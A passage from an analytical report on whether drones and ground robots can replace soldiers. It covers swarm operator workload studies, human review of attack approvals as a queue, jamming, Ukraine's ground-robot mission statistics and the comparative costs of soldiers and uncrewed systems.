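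To find out whether the commanders could cope, the researchers recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these signals to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 per cent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander struggled to issue orders during repeated network failures.

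The hardest day was when the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once in front of important visitors. Many blocked one another, and the commander began sorting them out by hand earlier than usual. During those first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. Workload tended to rise while a commander was composing an order and fall once it was sent. Starting a prepared plan hardly raised it.

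The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the main test days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On the visitors' day the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after 30 simulated ones had joined. Fewer were active at any one time, because batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the scenario quickly put many vehicles out of action. When the team placed 140 real vehicles in the launch area on the last day, two commanders shared the work.

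The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. Ordinary soldiers might do worse. The workload estimates are also rough. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job, and used an average from a model instead. Some estimates may also be too high, because stress raises the heart rate and could have made some moments look busier than they were.

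The swarm's commander also had help from other members of the team, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, looked after the software that passed on orders and told the commander which buildings to search. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a similar division of labour in another OFFSET team, which settled on five human roles. An operator directed the swarm, the commander followed events without directing it, an engineer monitored the network and the health of individual robots, and two further roles covered work in the field.

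One person could direct a large swarm as long as they could trust the software to choose the vehicles, but not when each choice affected somebody's safety. During some shifts the software assigned real and simulated vehicles interchangeably. A commander who wanted only simulated drones had to pick them out one by one, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone close to the safety crew. The commander told the researchers that this work left them feeling "red lined".

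Approving attacks is work of that second kind, and OFFSET did not test it. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, and the robots read and responded to them over Bluetooth, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a soldier. In the terms of the earlier staffing formula, the experiment shows that the number of operators per machine (*o*) can become very small, but it gives no figure for the reviewers (*r*).

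### Other tests

A DARPA contest in underground exploration suggests why a human supervisor is useful even when robots can manage without one. Each team could have only one supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes how one team built its robots to need very little supervision. During their first field deployment, the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places, and the supervisor spotted the errors. The team then gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. The workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the interface reduced it.

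Conditions are easier in commercial aviation. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study by Oregon State University and the delivery-drone company Wing, found that overall workload stayed well below the overload threshold of 60 in every condition. Delivery drones fly planned routes in airspace where nobody is trying to shoot them down or jam them, so their neglect times should be long. An army could expect similar results from supply drones well behind the front, but it has less reason to expect them near the front.

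In combat, the size of a swarm changes as the enemy destroys machines and new ones arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 volunteers recruited online a series of seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload.

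When the swarm shrank by two drones, the volunteers tended to find the task either as hard as before or harder than people who had watched the smaller number all along found it. Small increases had the opposite effect. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the differences in reported workload faded. This suggests that losing a few drones does not immediately relieve a busy operator, and that adding many drones at once may cause mistakes.

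These are modest effects in a laboratory task. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems, neither of which was tested with the clips. They also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, because the number varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. To interpret a claim that one person can command 100 robots, a planner therefore needs to know what the robots were doing.

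### Swarming in combat

Combat experience lags well behind the experiments. In August 2026 Steckler described swarming in Ukraine as immature, vulnerable to electronic warfare and still under the control of at least one pilot. In January the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". His judgement is somewhat more credible because his company sells autonomy and would gain from a more optimistic one.

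An FPV drone needs steering throughout its flight, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is one. Many of these drones now have terminal guidance, software that, if the link fails, keeps the drone heading for a target the pilot has already selected. If this software takes over for the last ten seconds of a ten-minute flight, it may determine whether the drone hits, but it raises fan-out only to about 1.02.

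Ukraine therefore still needs many pilots. Steckler reports that it trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and is recruiting more, and soldiers say a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Software could change those numbers only if it handled the long middle of the flight, including navigation and the search for targets, well enough that the pilot could look away.

### Approval as a queue

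If machines reach that point, the bottleneck will move from the operators to the people who approve attacks. Proposed targets will queue for review, and each will occupy a reviewer for some time.

If a force's drones and sensors flag 60 possible targets an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes 120 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy two reviewers completely. Two would not be enough in practice, because targets arrive unevenly. When several came at once, the reviewers would fall behind and have no spare time to catch up. The force therefore needs at least three reviewers. With three, each would be busy two-thirds of the time, just under the 70 per cent at which performance starts to suffer.

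If targets arrive at random and review times vary widely around the average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 53 seconds for a proposed target to be reviewed when there are three reviewers. A decision then takes nearly three minutes, including the wait. A fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to about ten seconds.

Filling one seat day and night takes about five people, so three seats need about 15. If each review took 20 seconds instead of two minutes, the same 60 targets an hour would take only 20 minutes to review, and one seat, or about five people, would be enough. A commander could use ten fewer people and still truthfully report that a human approves every attack, though a 20-second review may not be worth much.

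The queue also reduces the benefit of a high fan-out. If one operator supervises 50 drones and each drone proposes two targets an hour, reviewing them at two minutes per target takes 200 minutes every hour. Allowing for the 70 per cent limit, the force needs five reviewers, so the six people together handle about eight drones each. Doubling the operator's fan-out to 100 would require ten reviewers and raise the figure only to about nine drones per person.

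The average workload doesn't show how many reviewers a force needs at its busiest moments. If an enemy column came into view and the drones proposed 30 targets at once, three reviewers would need 20 minutes to review them. The last vehicles in the queue might escape if a human were in the loop, whereas with a human on the loop, the drones would attack most of the targets before anybody had looked at them. A force could keep enough reviewers on duty for such a burst, but they would have little to do for the rest of the day, and a force that is short of people is unlikely to keep them there.

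### Clearance times

Real approvals have often taken much longer than two minutes. According to Steckler, pilots recall waiting about five minutes for clearance to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These figures are recollections rather than averages from records. Under the fan-out formula, a five-minute wait in the earlier example would let one operator supervise about two machines, and an hour's wait barely more than one.

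The delay depends heavily on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Ground commanders grant clearance fairly quickly when the rules are permissive and more slowly when they are restrictive. Extra reviewers would shorten a wait caused by a queue, but they would do little when a commander wants to watch a house for longer before deciding.

Long clearances also tie up aircraft. If a force proposes 12 targets an hour and each clearance takes five minutes, on average one aircraft is waiting at any time. If each clearance takes an hour, 12 are waiting. A Reaper has the endurance to wait that long, but a small drone with 20 minutes of battery would have to return before the clearance came through. A force that relies on small drones therefore has a stronger reason to shorten the process than one that flies Reapers.

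Crews who come under attack may fire back without the normal clearance. Steckler asks whether an autonomous system could ever count as acting in self-defence, and notes that the rules of engagement needed to settle this do not exist. If the exception applied to machines, a drone might be allowed to fire without waiting for clearance once it had flown close enough to be shot at, even though no crew was in danger.

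### Jamming and short engagements

A person can approve a drone's attack from a distance only if the drone can send a picture and receive the approval. Jamming drowns out these signals with noise and has become one of the main defences against drones in Ukraine.

Networks can fail even without an enemy. During one OFFSET shift, mobile network problems kept the team from regularly using its real drones for the first hour and a half. Each time the network restarted, the team had to restart every vehicle. Soon after the launch that day, some drones began falling in high wind while the commander's display was receiving no data from them. The commander therefore could not order them home until the connection returned.

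The designers of an armed drone have to decide what it will do if it loses its link to the pilot. It can give up the attack, which keeps a human in the loop but lets anyone with a jammer stop it. With terminal guidance, it can continue towards the target the pilot chose, although the pilot can no longer call it off if a civilian car pulls up alongside. Or it can look for a target by itself, in which case nobody approves that particular attack.

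Ukrainian units also control drones through fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed by radio. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it does not save labour, because each drone still needs a pilot. Units have also lowered the resolution of the images that drones send back, to make them harder for the enemy to detect, which gives a reviewer less information. Radio links also interfere with one another, which is already a problem with hundreds of systems operating at once near the front. Putting ten drones under one person would not reduce the number of radio links if each drone still had to send its own video.

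Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, concludes from such difficulties that armed forces need machines that can complete a whole mission without a link, satellite navigation or human instructions. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But one of his examples is hard to dispute. A remotely controlled robot that loses its link while carrying a wounded soldier may stop in the open and leave the soldier under fire. Software that drove the robot home would not take any decision about the use of force away from humans, because the robot is not attacking anyone.

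The argument is weaker for attacks. When a drone is jammed, a small onboard computer has to recognise the target instead of a person, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on such computers than in their laboratory versions. Drones also have trouble with judgements such as whether a vehicle is already wrecked or a person is a civilian. DARPA's CODE programme, cited in *GURU* (2026), showed that aircraft can keep working together when cut off. One mission commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and no satellite navigation. But a commander who has lost contact with the aircraft cannot correct their mistakes.

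Even when the link holds, approval can take too long because targets and drones move quickly. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres during a two-minute review and more than four during a five-minute clearance. A drone flying at 30 metres a second that recognises a target 600 metres ahead will reach it in 20 seconds. It can circle while it waits for an answer, but circling drains its battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot it down.

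Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, expect autonomous machines to form units of platoon or even battalion size, and predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Petraeus is a retired US general, but this is a forecast, and how much a delay matters varies greatly with the target. A bridge will still be there after an hour's deliberation, while an incoming drone may leave only seconds to decide. Shooting down the drone also requires less deliberation, because nobody is aboard. The hard cases lie in between, such as a lorry that might be carrying shells or people and will soon be out of sight.

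A force can try to avoid both jamming and haste by approving attacks before launch, when the link still works. A reviewer could spend ten minutes assessing a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, instead of two minutes on each of 30 lorries, and save 50 minutes. But the reviewer would be approving attacks on vehicles that nobody had seen yet, and a bus might be on the road by the time the drones arrived.

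## What robots have and have not replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine is the largest test so far of whether machines can make up for missing soldiers. Its army is short of troops and has thousands of ground robots in service. The defence ministry publishes a monthly count of the robots' supply and evacuation work. These jobs involve no targets to approve, so giving them to robots does not weaken human control over the use of force. Other robots lay mines, guard positions or attack, but the ministry does not include them in its count.

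### The monthly count

Ukrainian forces completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). By early September the year's total was about 112,000. The ministry has since revised some months slightly, so the table uses the later figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The November figure comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026), which puts the total for the 11 months to November at 203,019.

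| Month (2026) | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

Growth has slowed since the summer. The daily average rose by 26 per cent from July to August, but by only 5 per cent from October to November. Bad weather, too few robots or too few crews could each explain the slowdown, and a few more months of data may show whether it lasts.

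A mission in this count is one supply or evacuation job a unit has planned in DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle. Specialists from Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, verify the result. According to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), DELTA then generates a report and awards the unit points. The unit can spend them on equipment in Brave1's online marketplace. According to the defence publisher Janes, units can earn points for replacing an ordinary supply run with an uncrewed one.

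Units therefore have a reason to log missions they might not have reported before. In two weeks of December 2025, 82 units joined the scheme and Brave1 verified 4,300 supply missions. Brave1's own count rose from 2,931 missions in November to 5,251 in December, the month when those units joined (Kabachynskyi, 2026, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*).

The number of units reporting robot missions also grew in 2026. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying that it had risen from 117 to 230 in five months. If those months were January to May, the average unit reported about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the whole increase in missions up to May could have come from more units reporting. Some of these units were probably using robots for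 the first time, while others may only have started to record missions they were already carrying out.

### Why the count does not show how many soldiers were freed

The ministry's monthly mission figures are not enough to work out how many soldiers the robots have replaced, because they don't include who would have done each job without a robot or how many people each robot's own team requires.

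The ministry's count of 31,769 robot missions in November, or 1,059 a day, does not show whether the robots freed any soldiers, because that depends on how many people each mission took. If each mission replaced a run by two soldiers in a pickup truck that took half a day including loading, the truck runs would have required the equivalent of 1,059 full-time soldiers. If one person can run a robot mission in half a day, the robots need about 530 people and free another 530. If a mission takes three people half a day, the robots need about 1,590, or 530 more than the trucks did.

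Robots would free more soldiers if the alternative were carrying supplies on foot. The robots carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). Ten soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each could move a typical load. If that also took half a day, November's missions would have occupied about 5,300 soldiers. Robots would still free about 3,700 of them if each robot mission needed three people. But some missions may have replaced nobody, because without a robot the commander would have left the position short of water for another night.

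These numbers, except for the missions and the loads, are invented to give a sense of scale. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported the American analyst Andrew Perpetua's estimate that Ukraine was short of 100,000 trained infantry. Supply robots could free several thousand soldiers and still cover only a small part of that shortage.

The little evidence available suggests that the crews that operate robots are not small. The analyst David Kirichenko told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that each robot mission "still needs a large team to manage everything", though crews may have shrunk since then. The team can sit kilometres from the fighting and control the robot by radio or fibre-optic cable, so its members are safer than soldiers making the same trip.

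### Supply

Robots have taken over supply more widely than any other task. Near the front, Russian drones target anything that moves, and supply runs are easy to predict because soldiers need food, water and ammunition every day. If a robot hits a mine or is hit by a drone, the army loses a machine and its load.

The ministry wants robots to do all frontline supply (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*, 2026). But its adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in May that the main constraint was connections rather than the vehicles. Hills, buildings and tree lines can block the signal even without jamming, and a robot that loses its link drops out of the mission.

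Software that can drive without a link would help. In November, a company of the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment showed a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The robot followed a three-dimensional map that soldiers had made by scanning the route with a laser. Its neglect time for steering was therefore much longer, but the scan added a job before the drive, and the crew still had to watch for mines and Russian drones along the way.

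On difficult ground, robots can also need help from soldiers who do not operate them. A photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows members of a mobile fire group helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside the road from Kramatorsk to Druzhkivka. In winter, electric robots have less energy available because batteries deliver less in the cold.

The army probably loses many robots too. By late August it had contracted for more than 22,000 in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Yet *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) put the number in use at several thousand in September. Manufacturers had presumably not delivered all the new robots, but the gap is also consistent with heavy losses. If the army had 5,000 robots, they averaged fewer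 than six supply or evacuation trips each that month.

Ukrainian officials say they hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026). The number is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally lists only 3,213 Russian robots since 2022. But the effect is plausible, and it would apply to Ukraine as well. An army that expects to lose robots has to keep some soldiers and vehicles ready to replace them, and those soldiers are not free for other work.

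### Evacuation

Evacuating a wounded soldier on foot can expose four stretcher-bearers to fire, and a drone that finds them may wound or kill several more. With a robot, only the soldiers who load the casualty have to come into the open, and a casualty who can still crawl may not need their help.

The points scheme strongly favours evacuating the wounded. ArmyInform reports a reward of 70 to 120 points for each wounded person evacuated, depending on the difficulty. Janes lists 40 points for destroying a tank and 12 for causing an enemy casualty. None of these rewards is for a unit managing with fewer people.

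Evacuations are nevertheless a small share of the missions counted. When Brave1 had verified 4,300 supply missions, it had verified about 60 evacuations, a share of about 1.4 per cent, though units had only just begun to report evacuations. Later National Guard figures suggest a similar share. *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026), from the news aggregator h.ua, reports that the Guard's units have used robots to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes and evacuate 499 soldiers. If each trip carried 250 kilograms, they made about 25,000 supply runs, or about 50 for every evacuation. If units across the country evacuated people at these rates, robots brought out roughly 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers between January and November.

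These evacuations keep stretcher-bearers alive, and some of the wounded recover and return to duty. They may not free any posts, however, because stretcher-bearers are often ordinary infantry who would have gone back to their trench afterwards.

### Mining and holding ground

Robots can also carry mines and explosives to places where engineers would be in the open. National Guard units have used them to lay 143,000 mines and other obstacles, according to h.ua. This work is absent from the mission count but may still save labour, because mines are heavy and a robot can carry more per trip than an engineer.

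Ground robots have also done some demolition work. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a visit to NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that specialises in armed ground robots. The unit's deputy commander said they had loaded three bombs onto a trailer, towed it onto a bridge that the Russians used for supplies, and blown the bridge up.

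Holding a position is harder to hand over to robots. A robot with a machine gun can cover a road or a field from a fixed spot, and NC13 once used one to pin down a Russian assault while aerial drones attacked it. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now perform only 10 per cent of the tasks they did before drones became a constant threat.

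Ukraine is very short of infantry, even if they do only a tenth of their old work, because their remaining tasks include being physically present. A few soldiers in a trench can notice someone creeping past in fog or at night, and they can search a cellar. In the summer of 2025 Russian troops broke through towards Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region, and Euromaidan Press judged that empty trenches were probably the main reason. Aerial drones were already watching much of the front by then, but they had not made up for the missing infantry.

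### Two houses north of Dobropillya

A year later, five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines in the same area and hid in a few small buildings north of the town. According to Noone, Ukrainian forces killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots, each armed with a heavy machine gun. Gwara Media (2026) reported what appears to be the same action on 14 July, based on a video by the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment. It also reported that there were five Russians, in two houses, and that no Ukrainian infantry took part.

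RBC-Ukraine's *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом* (2026) gives the order of events, again based on the regiment's account. It mentions only one ground robot, a Droid TW 12.7 with a turret-mounted 12.7-millimetre machine gun.

1. The robot drove up to the position under remote control.
2. Its operators opened fire from a distance.
3. Aerial drones joined in afterwards and made precise strikes on the position.
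4. People went to the position only after the machines, though RBC-Ukraine does not describe what they did there.

The Droid has software that can detect targets, lock onto them and help aim the gun, but soldiers controlled the robot and opened fire themselves. The operators also decided when to use the weapons, so the army had no separate reviewer's post to cut.

Noone counts five machines and five dead Russians, but none of the three reports gives the size of the Ukrainian team. Gwara Media identifies the three aerial drones as FPV drones, which take one pilot each. If all three flew at once and the two robots had one operator each, five people controlled the machines, or seven if each robot had both a driver and a gunner. If one pilot flew the drones in turn, three people could have been enough, with one operator per robot. The total must also include whoever found the Russians, gave the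 orders, prepared the drones, brought the robots forward and maintained the machines.

An infantry squad of a dozen soldiers, perhaps with drone support, could have attacked the same houses. The robots may therefore have reduced the number of people needed by a few, or not at all once support staff are included. They much more clearly reduced the danger, because nobody had to cross open ground towards a house with five armed men in it.

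### Other assaults by robots

Ukraine had made similar claims before. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position by themselves for the first time, without Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said the statement was mainly a public-relations move.

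The Deccan Herald describes, from video, one such surrender during an attack in the summer of 2025. Several small robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove up a valley towards a trench. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one robot drove in and exploded while the others waited nearby. Two Russians then held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Watling's objection that a robot cannot deal with prisoners is partly right here, because the robots made the men leave the trench but a person still had to take them in.

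The largest reported ground robot attack failed. According to Russian sources quoted in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman in early November. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were built to blow themselves up. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) writes that Russian drones defeated the robots, but expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

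Axe is right that a factory can replace robots more easily than an army can replace a company of infantry. But the robots did not necessarily save infantry lives in that attack, because cheap robots make it easier to attempt attacks with poor odds, and a commander with only infantry might never have ordered this one.

Robots also struggle to finish an assault. Reuters found that they have trouble with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian attack in which NC13 took part, robots broke into the Russian defences and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). Infantry still had to follow, although they may have faced fewer defenders.

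### Lives saved and posts saved

The ministry describes every mission as Ukrainian lives potentially saved. This is a claim about casualties, but people can easily mistake it for a claim about posts, the jobs an army has to fill. A robot saves a post if it lets the army do the same work with one fewer person, and it saves a life if it goes where a soldier would have died. A supply robot near the front may save lives but need more people than the truck it replaced, while a robot that guards a quiet warehouse may save posts but no lives.

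Cutting posts and avoiding casualties both reduce a personnel shortfall. Each post cut frees one person once, while avoiding casualties reduces the number of replacements the army needs month after month.

In the unfavourable case described earlier, the robots tie up 530 more people than the trucks did. If one crewed run in 100 would have led to a casualty, November's 31,769 missions would have avoided about 318 casualties. Two months at that rate would avoid about 636, more than the 530 extra people in the robot teams, so the army would be better off even without saving any posts. The gain would take longer to appear if many of the wounded would soon have returned to duty, or if Russian drones also found the robot teams.

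South Korea would not get this benefit in peacetime, so its border robots have to save posts.

### The people whom drones take up

Uncrewed systems can require a lot of labour. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. At three months per pilot, about 12,500 people were in training at any time, not counting their instructors or the people who repair the drones.

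The numbers show that the army has had to find tens of thousands of people for drone work while its trenches were short of infantry. The drone force did not necessarily grow by 50,000, because some of the new pilots replaced others who had been killed, wounded or moved, and some were already soldiers. Drones may still have reduced the number of soldiers needed, since Ukraine might have needed far more infantry and artillery without them.

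Units that specialise in robots have grown too. Khartiia, a Ukrainian formation, reported clearing a Russian position near Kupiansk with machines alone. The unit responsible, Lava, began as a battalion in September 2025 and became a regiment in April 2026, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). A regiment is normally larger than a battalion, so the unit's success led to more posts in it. It is unclear whether other units lost posts as a result.

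The robots also depend on a foreign company. Noone reports that Starlink satellite terminals keep operators connected for much longer than ordinary radio does, and that this made the action near Dobropillya possible. Starlink has blocked Russian forces from its terminals since February 2026. But Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, warned that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service. If they succeed, Ukraine may need its supply crews back at short notice, unless the robots can drive themselves by then. Noone adds that even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up ground between the two armies.

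### A substitute for soldiers, or a way to protect them

*Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) argues that robots are becoming a substitute for soldiers. Ukraine can build machines faster than it can train experienced soldiers, and its robots have carried out more than 25,000 missions in a month, a scale well beyond an experiment. The Third Army Corps has the most ambitious plan, which is to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. The article notes that this is one corps's goal, not a target for the whole army, and that a robot on a supply route "does not remove the need for infantry".

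The opposing view is that Ukraine needs troops more than robots. Its supporters can cite the infiltrations, the trenches that only infantry can clear, and the large teams that robots require. Robots may even hide the troop shortage, because an army that can use them to supply a position held by three exhausted soldiers may put off finding reinforcements.

On the published evidence, the first view is persuasive for supply runs but weak for holding and taking ground. The disagreement is partly about what "replace" means. If the Third Army Corps moves a third of its infantry from the trenches to jobs as robot operators and mechanics, it will have replaced a third of its frontline troops and made their work safer, but it will still need as many people.

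Better data could settle much of this. The most useful would be each brigade's total strength, including its robot teams and workshops, before and after it adopted robots, and the length of front it held. If brigades with robots held the same front with fewer people in total, robots would be replacing soldiers, but if only the number in the trenches fell, the army would have moved people to other jobs. The comparison would also need to include how often Russian soldiers got through, since a brigade can use fewer people by guarding its front less well.

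Brigades with and without robots are hard to compare directly, because commanders probably send robots to the most dangerous sectors first. But units joined the reporting scheme at different times, so analysts could compare each unit's results before and after it began using robots, and compare it with neighbours that had not yet started. They would have to separate units new to robots from those new only to reporting.

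For supply, the army would need to know how many working hours each delivered tonne took, including scanning the route, loading, repairs and recovering stuck robots. It would also need to know how many failed trips soldiers had to finish, and the casualties per tonne for both crewed runs and robot teams. DELTA already holds a verified record of each mission. If units added how many people prepared, ran and recovered the robot, and how many hours they spent on it, the ministry could start to work out how many soldiers its 200,000 missions had freed.

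## Whether the substitution saves money

In a war, a robot can be worth its price because it keeps a soldier alive. A defence ministry planning for peacetime also has to ask whether machines cost less over the years than the people they replace. Advocates often compare the price of a machine with a soldier's pay, which leaves out part of the cost of each.

### What a soldier costs

According to the Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates*, a US Army soldier at grade E-4, usually a specialist or corporal, costs $91,408 in fiscal 2027. Basic pay is $42,110 of that. The rest covers housing and food allowances, special pay, moving expenses, and contributions towards the soldier's pension and health care in retirement. Current health care for soldiers and their families adds an average of $14,677, which brings the total to about $106,000. A captain costs about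 $209,000.

The department warns against treating its standard rates as the full cost when deciding what mix of workers to employ. The government also pays to recruit and train soldiers, and it subsidises their groceries and child care. Veterans may receive further benefits from a separate department. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on the annual defence bill, cites an estimate that inflation-adjusted compensation per service member is 4.1 times its 1970 level. Some machines that were too expensive to replace soldiers then could therefore be worth buying now.

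When a force cannot fill its posts, a machine that covers a vacancy adds to the budget, because nobody was drawing a salary for that post. But attracting one more recruit instead can cost far more than the average soldier does. Suppose a force of 100,000 could attract 1,000 more people by raising everybody's pay by $1,000 a year. The rise for existing soldiers would cost $100 million a year, or $100,000 per extra recruit, on top of the recruits' own pay. The Pentagon's 2025 review of military pay called basic pay "a blunt and costly instrument" and listed targeted enlistment bonuses among the alternatives.

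Conscription costs a country more than its defence budget shows. The state can pay conscripts less than they would earn as civilians, but the country still loses the work they would otherwise have done. South Korea's border robots could therefore be worthwhile for the economy even if they increased the defence ministry's spending.

### What a machine costs

The yearly saving from replacing crewed equipment with machines is:

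*nC* + *V* − *M*

Here *n* is the number of people freed, minus those who operate, support or review the machines. *C* is the yearly cost of each person. *V* is the yearly cost of the crewed equipment. *M* is the yearly cost of the machines, including replacements for those lost, spare parts, software and communications.

In the invented example used earlier, two machines replaced one vehicle and freed three people. At $106,000 each, those people cost $318,000 a year. Suppose the vehicle cost another $100,000 a year to own and run. If each machine costs $300,000, lasts five years and needs $40,000 a year in parts, software and communications, the pair cost $200,000 a year and the army saves $218,000. If the machines last only one year, the pair cost $680,000 a year and the army loses $262,000. In a war the enemy would also destroy crewed vehicles, sometimes with their crews, so *V* would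 rise too.

Training can also change the result. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions, according to Steckler. If an operator then serves for three years, the Army pays for four years to get three years of work, which adds a third to the cost of each year of work. The Army's course for small drones takes only three weeks, so it adds little.

Some costs are hard to assign to a single machine. Steckler cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. A force recovers that money only if it uses the system widely. The US Navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012 to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, but did not clear it for operations until 2019 and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. Launch equipment is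 another such cost. In Ukraine, the catapults for larger drones break after about 20 launches.

An uncrewed machine is not necessarily cheap. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes pilotless fighters that may cost tens of millions of dollars each, and a 2026 budget request of $1.1 billion to buy medium-sized uncrewed warships. A $30 million aircraft that lasted 15 years would cost $2 million a year in purchase price alone, as much as 19 junior soldiers.

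### The Global Hawk and the P-8

*Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), compares the uncrewed Global Hawk with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft. The Global Hawk was cheaper on every measure, but the size of the gap varied. The table combines CBO's results with the assumptions quoted in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021).

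| | Global Hawk | P-8 | Global Hawk compared with P-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase cost | $239 million | $307 million | 22% lower |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 | 60% higher |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 | 38% lower |
| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 | 17% lower |

Recurring costs cover operating and maintaining the aircraft. Life-cycle costs also include the purchase price, spread over all the hours the aircraft will fly. Adding the purchase price narrows the gap, even though the Global Hawk is cheaper to buy, because CBO expected it to wear out or crash sooner, leaving fewer hours over which to spread its price.

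Subtracting the recurring cost from the life-cycle cost leaves a purchase cost of about $16,500 per flying hour for the Global Hawk and $12,400 for the P-8. At the yearly rates in the table, this implies a lifetime of roughly 14,500 flying hours, or about 15 years, for the Global Hawk and 24,800 hours, or about 42 years, for the P-8.

Crashes account for part of the difference. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost Global Hawks at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost no P-8s. At that rate, a fleet of 46 Global Hawks would lose about one a year. But the accident rate for uncrewed aircraft has fallen over time, so the historical figure may overstate later losses. The P-8's cost figures may have been too low, because they came from early in its service and aircraft tend to need more maintenance as they age.

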